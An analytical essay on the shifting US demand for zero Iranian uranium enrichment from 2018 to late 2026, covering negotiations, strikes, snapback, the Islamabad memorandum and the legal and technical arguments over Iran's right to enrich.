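The JCPOA's expiry dates were among Donald Trump's main objections to it, but at first he asked for longer limits, not zero enrichment. On 12 January 2018 he gave the European parties until May to agree a supplement to the deal whose restrictions would have "no expiration date". Brian Hook, a State Department official, negotiated with the E3 through the spring. They made progress on missiles and inspections but could not agree on the expiry dates, because the E3 were unwilling to make permanent limits that they had promised Iran would end.

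Israel wanted the United States to leave the deal altogether. On 30 April its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran, and argued that Iran had preserved its old weapons research for later use. Trump withdrew on 8 May and reimposed sanctions. At the time, the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying with the deal, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera.

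The demand for zero enrichment came two weeks later. On 21 May Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve conditions for a new agreement in a speech at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. One was that Iran "must stop enrichment and never pursue plutonium reprocessing". He also wanted a full account of Iran's past weapons work and access for inspectors to any site in the country. Most of the other conditions concerned missiles, detained Americans, and Iran's forces and allies in the region. In return he offered to end all sanctions and restore diplomatic relations.

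After leaving the deal, the United States no longer needed a position that the E3 could share. In July 2019 the White House rejected the 2013 concession itself, saying it had been "a mistake" to let Iran enrich "at any level". Trump's own aim had sounded narrower that May, when he said in Tokyo that the United States was "looking for no nuclear weapons", a goal that a strict cap on enrichment might have satisfied. The United States and Iran held no nuclear negotiations during his first term, so it is unknown whether he would have accepted such a cap.

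Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal and began to exceed them in July 2019. In January 2020, after an American strike killed General Qassem Soleimani, Iran announced that it would no longer observe any of them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

### Biden's return to a cap

Joe Biden promised during the 2020 campaign to rejoin the JCPOA if Iran returned to "strict compliance". His secretary of state, Antony Blinken, wanted to use the deal's restored cap on enrichment as the starting point for a "longer and stronger" agreement. The administration favored restoring the cap because Iran had more enriched uranium and better centrifuges under Trump's sanctions than under the deal, and officials saw no sign that further pressure would make it stop enriching.

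Indirect talks began in Vienna in April 2021 and had produced an almost complete text by March 2022. The remaining disputes were over three Iranian demands, not over whether Iran could enrich. Iran wanted Washington to remove the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps from its list of terrorist organisations, to guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, and to help close an IAEA investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Biden could not bind his successors, and 49 of the 50 Republican senators said in March 2022 that they would not support the agreement then taking shape. Iran therefore had good reason to expect that a Republican president would cancel it.

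In November 2022 Biden told a supporter that the deal was "dead", although he would not announce it. By then Iran was violently suppressing mass protests and supplying drones to Russia. An informal understanding in 2023 slowed Iran's production of uranium enriched to 60% for some months. The Biden administration never revived the demand for zero enrichment, but it left office with no cap on enrichment in force.

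### The "red line" of 2025

Trump restored his policy of "maximum pressure" on 4 February 2025. Under his directive, Iran was to be "denied a nuclear weapon", an aim compatible with either a ban on enrichment or a cap. In March he wrote to Khamenei proposing talks. The talks opened in Muscat on 12 April between Araghchi and Steve Witkoff, a property developer and Trump's special envoy. Oman carried most of the messages. Over the next seven weeks the American position on enrichment changed repeatedly.

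| Date in 2025 | Speaker | Position | Implication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 April | Witkoff | The US position "begins with dismantlement", with some room for compromise | Zero as an opening bid |
| 14 April | Witkoff | Iran does "not need to enrich past 3.67%" | The JCPOA's cap |
| 15 April | Witkoff | Iran must "stop and eliminate" its enrichment programme | Zero |
| 4 May | Trump | "Total dismantlement" is all he would accept | Zero, with the plants removed |
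| 7 May | Trump | "We haven't made that decision yet" | Undecided |
| 9 May | Witkoff | "No enrichment. That means dismantlement" | Zero, with the plants removed |
| 18 May | Witkoff | Not "even 1%" of an enrichment capability | Zero |
| 2 June | Trump | "We will not allow any enrichment of uranium" | Zero |

Witkoff made the 3.67% remark on Fox News, saying that the talks would be largely about verifying enrichment and then weaponisation. Within a day he posted the opposite position on X and added that any agreement had to be "a Trump deal". He did not explain the change. Press reports that week described a divided administration, in which Vance and Witkoff were more willing to compromise than Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Mike Waltz, the national security adviser. A 3.67% cap was also politically awkward because the deal Trump had spent a decade attacking had set the same limit.

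After visiting the White House on 7 April, Netanyahu said that an agreement would be acceptable only if it followed the example of Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and let the United States take the equipment away. On 8 May the Republican senators Lindsey Graham and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution calling for complete dismantlement. Trump had said the day before that he was undecided, and Witkoff declared zero enrichment a "red line" the day after. On 14 May 52 of the 53 Republican senators and 177 Republican members of the House wrote to Trump asking him to accept nothing less than complete dismantlement. The letters came too late to have produced the red line, but they made it politically harder to abandon. A 2015 law also required any agreement to go to Congress for review, and a deal that Trump's own party rejected would have looked as temporary to Iran as Biden's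 had.

Witkoff explained the zero-enrichment demand to ABC on 18 May, saying that "enrichment enables weaponization". Rubio had already described the arrangement Washington had in mind, in which Iran could have nuclear power stations but would import the fuel, as many other countries do.

Araghchi replied to Witkoff the same day, saying that enrichment would continue "with or without a deal". On 20 May Khamenei called the American demand nonsense and said that Iran was not waiting for anyone's permission. A few days later Araghchi wrote on X that Iran would accept a deal requiring zero nuclear weapons but not one requiring zero enrichment.

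The written proposal that Oman delivered at the end of May was reportedly softer than the public statements. It would have let Iran enrich to a low level for a time while the parties set up a regional consortium. The press reported this on 2 June, and Trump posted a denial within hours. He may have approved the compromise and disowned it once it became public, or his envoy may have gone further than he wanted. Khamenei rejected the proposal on 4 June.

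### The strikes and snapback

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before Witkoff and Araghchi were due to meet again in Muscat. On 22 June American aircraft bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. According to Murphy, the Israeli and American governments argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a weapon, but the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

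The June bombing changed what zero enrichment would require of Iran. In May, it had meant shutting down working plants. After the bombing, the known plants were no longer running, so Iran would have to promise not to restart them or build others. That was easier to carry out but probably harder to accept, because Iran's leaders had refused to give up the right to enrich in exchange for sanctions relief and would now be giving it up under bombardment. Khamenei said in September that Iran had not surrendered on enrichment and would not.

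The E3 then triggered snapback. Once a remaining party to the JCPOA gave notice, the earlier sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. The negotiators had designed the process so that Russia or China could not protect Iran with a veto, because any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution.

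Pompeo had tried to use the procedure in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed him, mostly arguing that the United States had lost the right to use it by leaving the deal. The E3 were still in the deal and could use the procedure until 18 October 2025. They gave notice on 28 August, offering to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume inspections, but the E3 considered this too little. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes on 19 September. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four, and the old sanctions resolutions took effect again on the night of 27–28 September.

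Snapback revived the Security Council's demand, first made in resolution 1696, for an open-ended suspension of enrichment. Washington wants a permanent ban, which goes further. Iran, Russia and China deny that the E3 had the right to trigger snapback, so they also dispute that the suspension binds Iran.

### Muscat, Geneva and the second war

Talks resumed in Muscat on 6 February 2026 and continued in Geneva on 17 February. Trump was sending warships to the region and threatening to attack Iran. American officials also wanted to discuss missiles and regional militias, but Iran would discuss only its nuclear programme.

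The two sides then gave incompatible accounts of the American position. On 20 February Araghchi said on *Morning Joe* that Washington "has not asked for zero enrichment" and that Iran had not offered any suspension. He said they were discussing how to ensure that Iran's nuclear programme, "including enrichment", stayed peaceful. The week before, Trump had said that he would not accept "any enrichment". Al-Monitor's *Iran's FM says US didn’t demand zero enrichment in nuclear talks* (2026) quotes a senior American official's reply, which the host, Joe Scarborough, relayed after the interview. The official said the negotiators had told Araghchi that "the president's position is no enrichment" but that "the burden is on you" to propose an alternative with suitable safeguards.

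The official's account explains most of the contradiction. If the American negotiators presented zero as Trump's position and then invited a counter-offer, Araghchi could tell himself that they had not made it a condition. He still overstated the case, because telling a negotiator that the president's position is no enrichment amounts to demanding zero. The official was also vague. He spoke of Iran having a nuclear programme "for power like every other country", but most countries with nuclear power buy their fuel and a few enrich uranium, so either government could have taken the phrase as support for its own view.

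The official asked for a detailed Iranian proposal "in a week, not three years". On 19 February Trump had said he expected to decide on military action within 10 to 15 days. Iran presented an offer, and after a further round in Geneva on 26 February Oman's foreign minister reported significant progress. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, nine days after Trump's statement. He has since defended the decision on grounds that leave little room for a negotiated limit. On 4 November he told reporters he would bomb Iran again "because long term, it's the only answer", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

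Iran gained new leverage in the war by shutting the Strait of Hormuz, the passage between Iran and Oman through which the Gulf states export most of their oil. After the ceasefire of 8 April, American and Iranian delegations met in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April but reached no agreement, and the United States then imposed a naval blockade on Iran. China Daily reported that Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, rose above $126 a barrel that spring. After the blockade began, the two governments were bargaining over shipping, the more urgent issue, as well as enrichment.

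By early June the nuclear talks had narrowed to four issues, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026): limits on enrichment, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. The discussion of enrichment limits is a sign of movement, since negotiators who insist on zero enrichment have no limits to discuss except how long it should last. The two sides had been discussing the length of a suspension.

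### What the Islamabad memorandum settled

The memorandum has fourteen short paragraphs. Trump, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, and Pakistan's prime minister signed it on 17 June, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). Xinhua dates the signing to 18 June, which fits better with a 60-day deadline of 17 August. NPR obtained its copy from an anonymous source. An American official had separately read the text aloud to reporters, and the transcript in Axios' *READ* has the same nuclear terms. Washington and Tehran therefore avoided the kind of dispute over wording that followed some earlier agreements with Iran.

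Paragraph 8 contains three nuclear provisions. Iran "reaffirms that it shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons", a promise it had already made in the NPT. The parties would settle what to do with the enriched uranium through a mechanism still to be agreed. The minimum would be "down blending on-site" under IAEA supervision, which means diluting the enriched uranium with natural or depleted uranium until it is little use for a weapon. The parties also agreed "to discuss the issue of enrichment" and Iran's other nuclear needs, on the basis of "a satisfactory framework" in the final deal.

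Thirteen months after Witkoff ruled out even 1%, Trump signed a document that did not include an end to Iranian enrichment, even as a goal. But the document also did not accept a "mutually defined enrichment programme", as the 2013 text had. Its reference to Iran's "nuclear needs" resembles the "practical needs" of the 2013 text and slightly favours Iran's position, but a government that wanted zero enrichment could still argue that imported fuel would meet those needs.

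Each government could claim success on the stockpile because of the word "minimum" in the memorandum. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that American officials told reporters Iran would have to at least dilute its uranium, which left room for their demand that the material leave the country. Iran could reply that dilution at home was enough. The text better supports Iran's reading, because the memorandum does not oblige Iran to agree to more than the minimum.

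While talks went on, Iran would "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" under paragraph 9, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces. Since Iran was not known to be enriching uranium, this amounted to a suspension. Unlike the Paris Agreement of 2004, however, paragraph 9 does not list the activities that Iran must stop. It does not say whether Iran could clear rubble at Natanz or assemble centrifuges. Nobody outside Iran could check the status quo either, since inspectors had no access to the bombed sites.

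The incentives were much larger than those of 2005. The United States promised to end all its sanctions on an agreed schedule as part of the final deal, and to develop a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion with its regional partners. The paragraph on sanctions also covers the Security Council's resolutions, so a final deal would also have undone snapback. Including the resolutions fits poorly with Iran's view that they never came back into force.

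The order of events mattered as much as the nuclear terms. Under paragraph 13, negotiations on the final deal would start only after both sides had begun to carry out the clauses on the ceasefire, the blockade, shipping, oil sales and Iran's frozen funds, and would continue only if both sides kept doing so. Neither government said publicly why Washington had agreed to postpone the enrichment question. The most likely explanation is that Trump wanted the strait open and oil prices down, and could not get either quickly if he first had to settle a question that negotiators had failed to settle since 2003.

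### How the memorandum lapsed

American and Iranian officials held high-level talks near Lake Lucerne in Switzerland on 22 June. The agreement on shipping broke down about two weeks later. CNA's *Trump says interim accord with Iran to end war is 'over'* (2026) reports that, after attacks on three tankers, the United States struck Iran again and revoked the licence that allowed it to sell oil. The Revolutionary Guards said they had hit American military targets in Bahrain and Kuwait in response. Trump said at a NATO summit on 8 July that the memorandum "is over" and that it was "a waste of time dealing with them", according to Ammon News' *Trump says Memorandum of Understanding with Iran 'is over'* (2026).

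He did not formally withdraw, and the 60-day clock kept running. But paragraph 13 had made the nuclear negotiations depend on measures that included oil sales. Washington removed one of those conditions when it revoked the licence, so Iran could argue that it no longer had to discuss enrichment. Washington could answer that the attacks on shipping had come first.

Reports from the final day, 17 August, conflict on whether the two sides had agreed to an extension. The Egyptian news site Vetogate's *مهلة الـ60 يوما تنتهي بلا اتفاق بين واشنطن وطهران* (2026) reports that Pakistani government sources told the Turkish agency Anadolu that both sides had agreed to one in principle, while a senior Iranian official denied to Reuters that there were any talks about it. The Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that an extension had been agreed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse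 as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*. Trump said the same day that the United States did not intend to extend the memorandum (Al Bawaba, *Trump rejects extension of Iran memorandum as 60-day window expires*, 2026). Paragraph 3 allowed an extension only "with mutual consent", so his refusal was enough to prevent one.

Iran's foreign ministry disagreed about what had expired. Prensa Latina's *Iran denies memorandum with US establishes 60-day deadline* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, as saying that the memorandum contained no ultimatum and no mandatory 60-day deadline for Tehran. He was wrong about the negotiating period, which the text limits to a "maximum 60 days", but he had a better point about the other terms. Paragraph 1 declares a "permanent" end to military operations, and no paragraph ends this promise, or the nuclear freeze in paragraph 9, if the talks fail. Only the time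 allowed for a final deal expired on 17 August. The ceasefire had already collapsed in July, when both sides launched strikes.

By the autumn neither government was treating the memorandum as binding. In September the two exchanged their heaviest strikes on shipping in some time, according to China Daily's *UN chief warns against stoking Gulf tensions* (2026), and Trump said the war could end after the midterm elections. Late that month he rejected a peace plan. Iran said it would reopen the strait only if its conditions were met, and a senior official said Iran was showing no flexibility on the nuclear programme (Reuters' *Iran insists on diplomatic solution after Trump rejects peace plan* (2026)). When Vance spoke to Reuters on 5 October, the agency described the conflict as a seven-month war that had not yet ended.

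### From a "meaningful" reduction back to zero

In that interview, Vance demanded a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity, the mildest demand from a senior American official since Witkoff's 3.67% limit. A reduction normally leaves some capacity in place, but Vance did not give a baseline. The bombing had already cut capacity far below its May 2025 level, and measuring a further reduction from whatever centrifuges have survived would require an inventory that only inspectors could supply.

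A senior Iranian official rejected the demand two days later and called recognition of Iran's right to enrich a "red line", the term Witkoff had used for the opposite position (The Yeshiva World's *TEHRAN DRAWS RED LINE*, relaying Reuters). Iran thus turned down what may have been an opening towards a cap on enrichment. The official's objection was partly about recognition, which the parties had left open in 2013.

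Vance gave no reason for softening the demand. The election was four weeks away and the war was unpopular. After the Republicans lost, he wrote on 4 November that "the reason we lost is the war". Before the vote he had sent Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, a letter proposing direct talks. Rezaei treated the letter as a sign of Iranian victory. Araghchi called it positive but saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage".

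The diplomatic opening closed in November. On 9 November, Iran was defending a proposal that it said could restart talks within two days, after Rubio had called some of its conditions "outrageous and ridiculous" (CNA's *Iran defends two-day proposal for peace talks after US rejects conditions* (2026)). Rezaei then said that Iran would not let even a single particle of its enriched material leave the country (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026)). His statement hardened Iran's tone more than its position, since the memorandum had required only that the material be diluted inside Iran. Washington, meanwhile, was asking Iran for a written guarantee of zero enrichment.

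On 12 November Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal because "we've got their money" and "we've got their Strait!" He told Vance, the official who had done most to reopen the question of a cap, to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities. The Arms Control Association infers that Trump does not plan to focus on an agreement, but is also unlikely to escalate the war because he would face opposition from both parties. Israel has been pressing him to restart large-scale strikes, and so far he has resisted.

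In 2018 and 2025, Israel and Republicans in Congress pushed Washington towards demanding zero enrichment. In 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and pressure from voters pushed it the other way, and the American position softened in June and again in October. Both times, Washington became willing to leave more unresolved, but it has not said since April 2025 that Iran may enrich to any stated level.

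### Guterres's proposal and the position in December

António Guterres, in his last weeks as UN secretary-general, has tried to link the two disputes. In an interview on 1 December, he called the February attack "a clear miscalculation" and outlined a deal in which Iran would keep limited enrichment and restore free navigation in the strait. "I think a deal is achievable," he said, according to Ya Libnan's *UN chief calls US attack on Iran ‘miscalculation,’ sees deal possible* (2026).

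Guterres repeated the idea on 5 December at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, this time with a number, though reports of it differ. The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*, drawing on The Guardian, quotes him as saying that the NPT gives countries the right to enrich for civilian purposes "up to 3.75%". Al Jazeera's report, carried in the Dominican Republic Post, gives the figure as "three point something percent". The Spanish agency EFE's *Irán responde a Guterres que no le corresponde reconocer su derecho* (2026) puts it at around 3%. He evidently named a level a little above 3%, and was probably thinking of the JCPOA's 3.67%.

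Whatever the exact figure, he attributed it to the wrong document, because the NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment. The mistake gave Iran an easy reason to object to a proposal that largely favoured it. Iran's mission in Vienna replied on 6 December that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument establishes what Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) calls a "3-percent ceiling". As examples of peaceful uses, the mission gave uranium enriched to 20% for medical isotopes and to higher levels for naval propulsion. The next day Iran added that it was not for the secretary-general to recognise its right to enrich or to fix the level.

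Iran was right about the NPT, but its reply does not rule out a cap of about that size. In 2015 it accepted a 3.67% limit for a limited period in exchange for sanctions relief, whereas a ceiling in the NPT would be permanent and Iran would get nothing for observing it. The mention of naval propulsion is less reassuring, because submarine reactors can run on uranium close to weapons-grade, and a government preparing to accept a low cap would have little reason to bring them up.

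The United States had not accepted the trade by 7 December. It was still resisting any deal that would let Iran continue enrichment or keep its stockpile in the country, and it was still blockading Iran's oil exports. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that Araghchi said Washington could regain Iran's trust either by meeting seven Iranian demands or by taking confidence-building measures that would let the two sides discuss those demands. Qatar and Pakistan were still mediating. Since September, Iran's parliament had been considering an urgent version of a bill to leave the NPT, and Araghchi told the Doha Forum that the treaty had failed to protect Iran. Trump had put off his decision on further action, telling Fox News in November, "We'll see what happens after January 1."

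## The case for zero enrichment

American demands have shifted with events, but supporters of zero enrichment have made much the same case since 2013. That October, Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran should stop all enrichment, send its enriched uranium abroad and dismantle Fordow and the advanced centrifuges at Natanz. Foreign Affairs' *Demanding Zero Enrichment From Iran Makes Zero Sense* (2014) reported that by December a bipartisan group of senators, including Robert Menendez, Mark Kirk and Charles Schumer, held that talks would succeed only if they eliminated Iran's fuel cycle, a view the article opposed. In May 2025, 229 Republican members of Congress wrote to Trump seeking a similar outcome.

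Matthew Kroenig, a vice president of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, renewed the argument in Foreign Policy in May 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Kroenig published in Foreign Policy on Iran's uranium enrichment* (2026) summarises his position that Iran has no right to enrich and that Trump should seek permanent zero enrichment. Mark Dubowitz and Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute that favours economic and military pressure on Iran, set out the most detailed terms in *Reported U.S. Demands on Iran Fall Short of Eliminating Tehran's Threat* (2026). They published it two days before the February attack, in response to press reports from the Geneva talks. According to those reports, the United States had asked for a permanent ban on enrichment but was considering an Iranian request for "token" enrichment, at 1 to 1.5% or at up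 to 20% for the Tehran Research Reactor. Dubowitz and Stricker called this "a grave mistake". They wanted Iran to stop enriching, destroy its centrifuge factories, disclose its past weapons work and accept unrestricted inspections.

### Iran's need for the fuel

Stricker's *6 Essential Requirements for a Good Iran Nuclear Deal* (FDD, 2026) argues that Iran has no legitimate need to enrich. Bushehr and the Tehran Research Reactor both run on foreign fuel, as Ruhe points out in *How the MOU's "Nuclear Status Quo" Negates a Good Iran Deal* (2026), written for JINSA, an American institute that works closely on Israel's security. Most other countries with reactors also buy their enriched uranium. Menton's *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (2026) says that most states have found this cheaper than making it and less likely to arouse suspicion.

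Enrichment for a power reactor costs relatively little. Holdren estimates that a large reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year. Even at $200 per SWU, a high price by historical standards, that would cost about $29 million. FDD estimates that the American naval blockade was costing Iran $435 million a day in the spring of 2026. If that is even roughly right, Iran was losing about as much every two hours as a year's enrichment for Bushehr would cost.

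Iran answers that a supplier can cut it off, and some history supports this. In the 1970s the shah's government lent money to Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and took an indirect 10% share. After the 1979 revolution Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. The failure of the 2009 fuel swap for the Tehran reactor reinforced Iran's concern about relying on suppliers.

But a small enrichment plant would give Iran little protection against a cutoff of fuel supplies. Even before the 2025 strikes, Iran's centrifuges could not have kept Bushehr running, and any cap Washington might accept would allow far less enrichment. Iran would also have to manufacture fuel assemblies that fit a Russian-designed reactor. A few years' supply of finished fuel stored in Iran would protect it better, and finished fuel is harder to turn into a weapon than UF6 gas. The E3 offered a five-year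 reserve in 2005, though it would have been held in a third country. Stricker proposes that the United States or another government commit to supplying fuel rods.

Some supporters of zero enrichment go further and say that Iran has so much oil and gas that it has never needed nuclear power. Andrew McCarthy, a former federal prosecutor, makes this claim in National Review's *There Is No International-Law ‘Right’ to Enrich Uranium*. This argument is much weaker, because the United Arab Emirates also exports oil and has built four power reactors, and Washington began helping Iran with nuclear energy in the 1950s.

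The economic argument is therefore a good one against enrichment, though not against reactors. It shows that Iran wants centrifuges for some reason other than cheap fuel. The likely reasons are the option of building a weapon, bargaining power and national pride. The last two matter more to Iran's leaders after two decades of sanctions and two wars over the programme.

### What a small plant preserves

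Supporters of zero enrichment also object that a small plant would preserve most of what Iran would need for a large one. Stricker notes that most of the work of reaching weapons-grade uranium is done by the time enrichment reaches 5%. Dubowitz and Stricker write that even token enrichment to 1% represents roughly half the technical effort.

That second figure is wrong if effort means separative work. Holdren's method shows that uranium at 1% has had a little under 20% of the work done, and that the halfway point comes just above 2%. A stock of 1% uranium would therefore be a modest head start. The plant would matter more, because its operators could enrich well beyond 1% by feeding the same uranium through the centrifuges again or connecting the machines differently. Dubowitz and Stricker are right that once a plant exists, the choice to enrich further is largely political.

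A working plant also maintains the skills of engineers and suppliers. Its engineers learn why rotors fail and how to balance a cascade, and it gives Iran a lawful reason to order high-strength steel, carbon fibre and vacuum pumps and to make parts. Stricker expects this expertise to fade over a long ban, provided that Iran also destroys its centrifuges and the factories that build them. She would not let Iran keep advanced centrifuges even in storage, because a few hundred IR-6 machines could allow a rapid breakout. This is true if Iran still has highly enriched uranium to put into them. Starting from natural uranium, 300 machines with the output Holdren gives for Iran's newest models would need about twenty months to three years to produce enough for an implosion bomb.

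Stricker is also replying to the American officials who accepted a cap on enrichment in 2013 when she says she expects expertise to fade. She is probably right about the practical skills engineers learn by running machines, but less likely to be right about designs, which Iran can keep on paper.

### A rule without a number

Supporters also argue that a total ban would be simpler to enforce, because even a single cascade enriching uranium would be a violation, whatever the purity of its product. Under a cap, when inspectors report a small excess, governments must decide whether it is worth a crisis. In 2016 Iran twice exceeded the JCPOA's 130-tonne limit on heavy water by less than a tonne. It shipped the surplus abroad, and the other parties did not penalise it.

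Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, and Sharon Squassoni, a former State Department official, think the danger is "that Iran is enriching at all", not the level to which it enriches (*Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, 2025). They trace the idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, in which American experts concluded that inspectors watching a national enrichment plant could not detect a diversion early enough to stop a bomb. Sokolski and Squassoni would bar enrichment in every country without nuclear weapons, including American allies.

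Politics can weaken enforcement too. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations calls zero enrichment "absolutely necessary" and argues that a leader who has praised an agreement will be slow to admit that it has failed. But this would be just as true of a leader who had signed a ban on enrichment.

A ban on enrichment would clearly prohibit running centrifuges, but negotiators would still have to define which preparatory steps it covered. Iran and the E3 spent most of 2004 disputing the scope of their agreement to suspend enrichment.

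Caps also expire, which was Trump's original complaint about the JCPOA. Dubowitz and Stricker add that Trump leaves office in January 2029, and Iran may then face a president less willing to use force. A promise never to enrich would be just as vulnerable to a change of president. This explains why they so strongly emphasize destroying equipment, which Iran would need years to replace regardless of who was in the White House.

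### Concealment and bomb damage

Iran built Natanz in secret, and until 2003 it ran a weapons programme, the Amad Plan, which it has never fully disclosed. Ruhe accuses Iran of lying about that work even while implementing the JCPOA. He also criticises the 2015 negotiators for failing to take a full inventory of Iran's centrifuges, which left later inspectors without a baseline. An article by JCFA, an Israeli research institute, concludes that Iran cannot claim the benefits of a treaty it has violated "in a most fundamental way".

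This record is a good reason not to rely on Iran's word, but it also makes a ban hard to verify, since Iran would have to declare every centrifuge before anyone could confirm that it had destroyed them all. Ruhe accepts this and wants a complete accounting of Iran's uranium, machines and sites before nuclear talks go ahead. The record also includes the years after January 2016, when the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits on its declared enrichment.

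The newest argument is that war has made zero enrichment achievable. The Foreign Affairs article dismissed the demand in 2014 on the ground that the United States could not prevent Iran from enriching. But Iran is not known to have enriched uranium since June 2025. FDD estimates that the strikes of 2025 and 2026 increased the time Iran would need to build a crude nuclear device without foreign help, from about six months to as much as two and a half years.

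However, bombing can halt enrichment more easily than it can make Iran promise to give it up. Two specialists largely agree on this in an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Mohammad Ayatollahi Tabaar thinks that Iran is unlikely to rebuild industrial-scale enrichment soon, but that its success in closing the Strait of Hormuz may persuade it that it can safely begin rebuilding underground. Jane Darby Menton observes that war has not softened Iran's insistence on a right to enrich. Stricker concedes that Iran would probably reject many of her terms, and her fallback is a firm 20-year ban with verified destruction of the plants. By 1 June, according to FDD Action (2026), she was worried that the period under discussion had shrunk to 12 to 15 years.

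### Libya as a model and a warning

Netanyahu's model for a ban on enrichment is Libya. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The following month, American aircraft began carrying the nuclear equipment to Tennessee. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Supporters of zero enrichment argue this shows that a hostile government can surrender its whole programme quickly, let inspectors confirm it and be rewarded.

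Libya had much less to surrender than Iran does. It had bought centrifuges, parts and a bomb design from Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, but it had never operated an enrichment plant. Most of its expertise was foreign, so Libya could not easily start again once the equipment was gone, whereas Iran designs and builds its own centrifuges.

Iran's leaders pay more attention to what happened next. In March 2011 NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces in support of an uprising, and in October rebels killed him. Khamenei cited Libya as a lesson within days of the first air strikes, saying that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West. Disarmament did not cause the uprising, and Libya in 2003 was years from a usable weapon. Still, a nuclear-armed Libya might well have deterred NATO, and no Iranian leader can rule that out.

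Iran's own experience complicates the lesson. It kept its centrifuges without building a bomb and was attacked twice, so enrichment alone did not protect it. Supporters of zero enrichment can argue that Iran has suffered enormous losses for a capability that failed to deter anyone, while Iranian hardliners can conclude that Iran should have built a bomb. McCarthy, who wants zero enrichment, describes the hardliners' reasoning when he says Iran's leaders see that the United States has attacked them and left North Korea alone. A Libyan-style deal would therefore need an assurance that Iran's leaders would still believe after giving up their equipment. After two attacks during negotiations, it is hard to see what assurance Washington could offer.

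### Does Article IV include enrichment?

The United States and Iran have fought over whether Iran has a legal right to enrich uranium, even though the answer would not change the number of centrifuges in Iran. They do so because the answer determines whether the US demand for zero enrichment would require Iran to give up a right or would only deny it a favour.

Article IV of the NPT protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy without naming any technology. In November 2013, days before the Geneva interim deal, a senior American official told reporters that the article "neither confers a right nor denies a right" to enrich, for Iran or anyone else (Daily Alert, *U.S. Official*, 2013). After the deal, Kerry went further and said the treaty made it "very, very clear" that no such right existed (Scoop, *Interview With George Stephanopoulos of ABC on Iran Deal*). By August 2015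 he was again saying, more accurately, that the treaty does not address the question.

Iran reads the right to nuclear energy as covering every peaceful part of the fuel cycle, including enrichment to any level. It also holds that other states must respect its choices, and that sanctions and attacks on its plants therefore violate the treaty. Zarif claimed support from the 2013 deal, which he said referred to Iran's enrichment programme "in two distinct places" (Al-Monitor, 2013). Under the deal's preamble, reproduced in USIP's *Geneva Deal I*, Iran would enjoy "its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". But the preamble repeats the treaty's language and does not connect this right to enrichment.

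Kroenig denies that there is a right to enrich and treats this position as long-standing American policy. In a passage quoted by Mosaic (2015), he wrote that the United States had "always opposed" the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, even to allies, and should make no exception for Iran. McCarthy argues that Article IV refers only to producing nuclear energy, which a country can do with imported fuel, and that the drafters could easily have added enrichment if they had meant to include it.

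McCarthy's argument would also rule out a right to power reactors or uranium mines, since Article IV does not mention those either. He correctly adds that some reactors need no enriched uranium, but the usual type is the heavy-water reactor, and the E3 asked Iran to stop building one at Arak because of the plutonium it could produce.

The negotiating record partly supports each side. Several countries proposed amendments that would have written a right to the whole fuel cycle into the treaty, but all failed. Sokolski and Squassoni take this as evidence that no right exists, and add that Britain, Sweden and some developing countries argued against allowing fuel-making at all. They were told that the point would come up later, but it never did. However, the negotiators did not adopt a prohibition either. Goodman (2026), drawing on 30 years in the State Department, cites more telling evidence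 in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*: during the negotiations, the United States told other governments that the treaty would not prohibit them from enriching uranium or stockpiling it under safeguards, and in 1968 the Johnson administration told the Senate the same. These statements carry unusual weight because the United States had drafted the text with the Soviet Union.

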